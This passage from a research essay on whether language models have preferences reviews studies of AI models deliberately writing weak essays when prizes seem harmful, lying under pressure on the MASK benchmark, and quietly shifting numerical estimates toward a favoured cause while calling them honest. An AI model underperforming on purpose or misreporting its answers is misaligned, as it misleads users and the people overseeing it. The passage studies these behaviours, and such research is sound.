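But a simpler explanation is that words like "bioweapons" may partly trigger a habit of refusing, and a model that is close to refusing may write poorly whether or not this prevents any harm. Zhao and colleagues found that pushing a model towards refusal needn't change whether it judges a request harmful. To separate the explanations, researchers could reverse the prize, so that a winning essay would end the weapons research. A model that wanted to prevent harm should then write at least as well as usual, while one reacting to the words should still write badly.

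If the models did write badly on purpose, they were also not fully honest, because someone who asks for a good essay and gets a deliberately weak one without explanation is misled about what the writer was trying to do. An aversion to harm can therefore conflict with honesty, and a system with both would need some way to decide between them.

### Whether the models believed in the prizes

One reader of the post objected that the models could probably tell the contest was fake. Nora won't walk to a shop she thinks is imaginary, however much she wants tea. The researchers replied that the harmful prizes did affect the writing, even though they appeared in the same kind of prompt. They added that when models wrote out their reasoning before answering, the models rarely expressed suspicion and much more often seemed to take the contest seriously.

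The first reply isn't conclusive, because a reaction to harm may not depend on believing the harm is real. People look away from violence in films even when they know it is staged. The second is better evidence, but a model might represent a scenario as fake without writing that down. Gurnee and colleagues found such internal representations in some safety tests, so researchers could look for them here.

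Another reader cited *Motivation in Large Language Models* (2026) as evidence that preferences do guide models' behaviour. Nahum, Sklar and colleagues asked five older models to rate, from 0 to 100, how motivated they were to do various tasks. Explaining computer code tended to score high, and counting from one to a billion scored low. In separate sessions, the models had to choose between two tasks and do the one they chose. They were more likely to choose the task they had rated higher, and their ratings also correlated with how well they performed (about 0.33 to 0.41 on average).

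The prize experiment's researchers replied that a model's rating of a task may be a prediction of how well it will do. Someone who says she would rather translate from French than from Finnish may only be reporting which language she knows. Their experiment avoided this problem by keeping the task the same and changing only the prize.

Models' preferences seem to influence what they choose and refuse more reliably than how well they work. Nahum and colleagues found that promising $1,000 for a task made models more likely to choose it, but that messages meant to motivate them didn't consistently improve their work. Messages that called the task pointless did make it worse. *When Do LLM Preferences Predict Downstream Behavior?* (2026) also found that models' preferences predicted their advice about donations and what they refused to do, but had mixed effects or none on how well they performed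 tasks.

The best evidence against this generalisation comes from an exploratory experiment in *Value Leakage* (Betley, Treutlein and colleagues, 2026). The researchers told models to send bitcoin to a named recipient, using a tool that always returned an error, and counted how many times each model tried before giving up. All the models tried more often for some recipients than for others. Claude Opus 4.8 and Gemini 3.1 Pro tried most often when they could choose the recipient. This looks like effort guided by a preference, but repeating a failed command is weaker evidence of a desire than trying another way to reach the goal.

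### When the situation changes

Someone who wants something should still want it when a question is worded differently. In *What Do LLMs Want?* (Cook, Kazinnik and colleagues, 2026), researchers gave language models a sum to divide between themselves and another party who had no say. Most models split it roughly equally. When the researchers disguised the social side of the decision, for example by presenting it as a currency exchange, the models kept more for themselves.

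This could mean that the models never wanted fairness and had only learned that people approve of equal splits. But a person who cares about fairness may also behave differently at a currency desk, because she no longer thinks she is sharing anything. To interpret the change, we need to know how the models understood the situation.

*Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models* (2026) reports a similar gap. Every model's answers to standard tests of preference suggested that it cared a great deal about the environment, but its choices in strategic games suggested that it cared much less.

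Arghal, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents*, studied a model's behaviour and internal states together to find out what it takes its situation to be. They gave GPT-OSS-20B, a language model with public weights, a text map of a maze and told it to reach a goal square, one move at a time. They compared its moves with the shortest route. The model made more mistakes in mazes that were larger or had more walls. But it did just as well when they rotated or reflected a maze, or swapped the start and the goal, so it had not simply learned to favour one direction.

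In mazes where a locked door blocked the way, the model always fetched the key it needed and then reached the goal. We would expect this of an agent that wants to reach the goal and sees the key as a means to it. But when the researchers removed the door and left the key, the model still picked up the key in 17% of its attempts, and three quarters of its wrong moves were towards it. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model collected the key about two thirds of the time. It may have learned from text about games that keys are worth having. The agents in Langosco and colleagues' chest game started with no such knowledge, and they also collected keys they couldn't use.

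The researchers then used probes to reconstruct the maze as the model represented it. The probes identified about 70% of the squares correctly and usually placed the goal close to its real position. The researchers could then judge the model's moves by its own apparent beliefs. Someone who walks into a cupboard while looking for the bathroom may still be trying to reach the bathroom. On average, about 58% of the moves that were mistakes in the real maze were good moves in the reconstructed one.

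This experiment comes closer than the others to testing Stalnaker's definition, because it judges the model's moves by what the model seems to believe. It also bears on the view that a desire must represent its object, because the probes found a representation of the goal's location. Both findings need some caution. In an open maze, two of the four possible moves often lead towards the goal, so a move could fit the reconstructed maze by chance. The model's moves also fitted the real maze better than the reconstructed one. Finally, changing the model's activations affected its moves only when the researchers changed every layer at once, so they couldn't establish which representation guided the model.

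The model was also following an instruction, so we can't tell from the experiment whether it wanted to reach the square or wanted to do as it was told. C and D could both have done it. But researchers could use the same approach to tell them apart on questions of honesty. They could reconstruct what a model takes to be true and what it thinks the user believes, then look at cases where the two differ. D's answers should match what it takes to be true, while C's should match what it thinks the user believes whenever it expects the user to reward agreement.

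### Honesty under pressure

Ren and colleagues' MASK benchmark tests honesty more directly by comparing what a model says under pressure with what it says otherwise. Each of its 1,500 examples concerns a checkable fact, such as the poverty rate in the United States in 2020. To find out what the model believes, the researchers ask about the fact three times without pressure, and add two indirect questions if the answer is yes or no. Another language model then identifies which answer each response commits the tested model to.

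The researchers checked 150 examples by hand and agreed with the automatic result in 86% of them. *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025) lists the six kinds of pressure. Some prompts ask for invented statistics or disinformation, and some ask the model to continue a draft that already contains falsehoods. Others give the model private information and encourage it to tell the user something else. The last kind tests whether the model will repeat a falsehood it has already told, which is useful because an agent that cares about honesty should correct the falsehood.

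Among the ten leading models whose scores Ren and colleagues published in March 2025, Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied least often and Grok 2 most often. None of them openly told the truth in more than 46% of the examples. They often avoided the question instead, which the benchmark doesn't count as lying. Its main measure is the proportion of examples without a lie, so a system with no desires could get a perfect score by never answering. The proportion of openly honest answers is a better sign of a desire to be honest, although a person who wants to be honest may also have good reasons to say nothing.

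MASK tests how strongly a model is disposed to be honest compared with its other dispositions, by measuring what it does when honesty conflicts with something else, such as following an instruction. A model that lies in the test may still want to be honest, just as people who value honesty sometimes lie when their jobs are at risk. A model may also pass without representing honesty.

The benchmark could separate C from the other three systems, because only C would lie if it expected the person applying the pressure to approve of the lie. But if C had learned that raters disapprove of such lies, it would pass too. A fairer test would apply a kind of pressure that C had never seen its raters judge.

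Researchers could separate B from D by pairing each example with a harmless version. Ren and colleagues deliberately left out obvious fiction, such as a request to say that the Moon is made of cheese. Suppose a model refuses to put a false poverty rate in a press release and is then asked to write a line for a play in which a dishonest politician states the same figure. D would write the line and B would refuse again. A model that wrote both the press release and the line might still have the concept of a lie, but it would either be treating the press release as fiction or not mind lying.

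### Answers that drift towards a preferred result

MASK can detect a lie only when the model has a settled belief that the lie contradicts. The main experiments in *Value Leakage*, by Betley and colleagues, used questions on which models have no such belief. For example, a user asked a model to estimate as accurately as possible how many spots there are on all living giraffes. He added that he had a bet with a friend, and that he would donate to a good cause if the estimate fell on one side of a certain number and to a bad cause if it fell on the other. For most of the models, estimates tended to shift towards the side that helped the good cause.

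In one example, money from a bet would go to a good cause if Claude Opus 4.6 gave an estimate below 40 million. In a summary of its reasoning, the model first dismisses the bet as an attempt to manipulate it. It then lowers its estimate from 54 million to 48 million, which it calls its honest answer, then to 41 million and finally to 36 million. A Qwen model that faced a similar bet wrote openly in its reasoning that it should aim for a number that helped the good cause. The results don't fairly rank different companies' models, because the researchers first developed their tests on Claude models.

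These results make it harder to say that models' preferences don't affect what they do. The prize experiment mostly compared outcomes that were good to different degrees, but the bet compared a good cause with a bad one, and the harmful prizes compared a bad outcome with none. Choosing a different number also takes no extra skill. Models may respond to a clear moral difference, especially when they can easily act on it, even if they don't work harder to help pandas.

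The giraffe estimates also suggest that a trained tendency to be truthful may not cover every case of dishonesty. B would allow any of the estimates, because it doesn't believe any exact number is true, so none of them contradicts its beliefs. The version of D that wants honesty as such would have to notice that it kept revising its estimate in one direction, and either stop or tell the user.

C might shift its estimate too, if it thought the user hoped the good cause would win, and the Qwen model's reasoning did mention that hope. To test whether a model was serving the good cause or the user, researchers could add to the prompt that the user secretly hopes to lose the bet and fund the bad cause. C's estimate should then move the other way.
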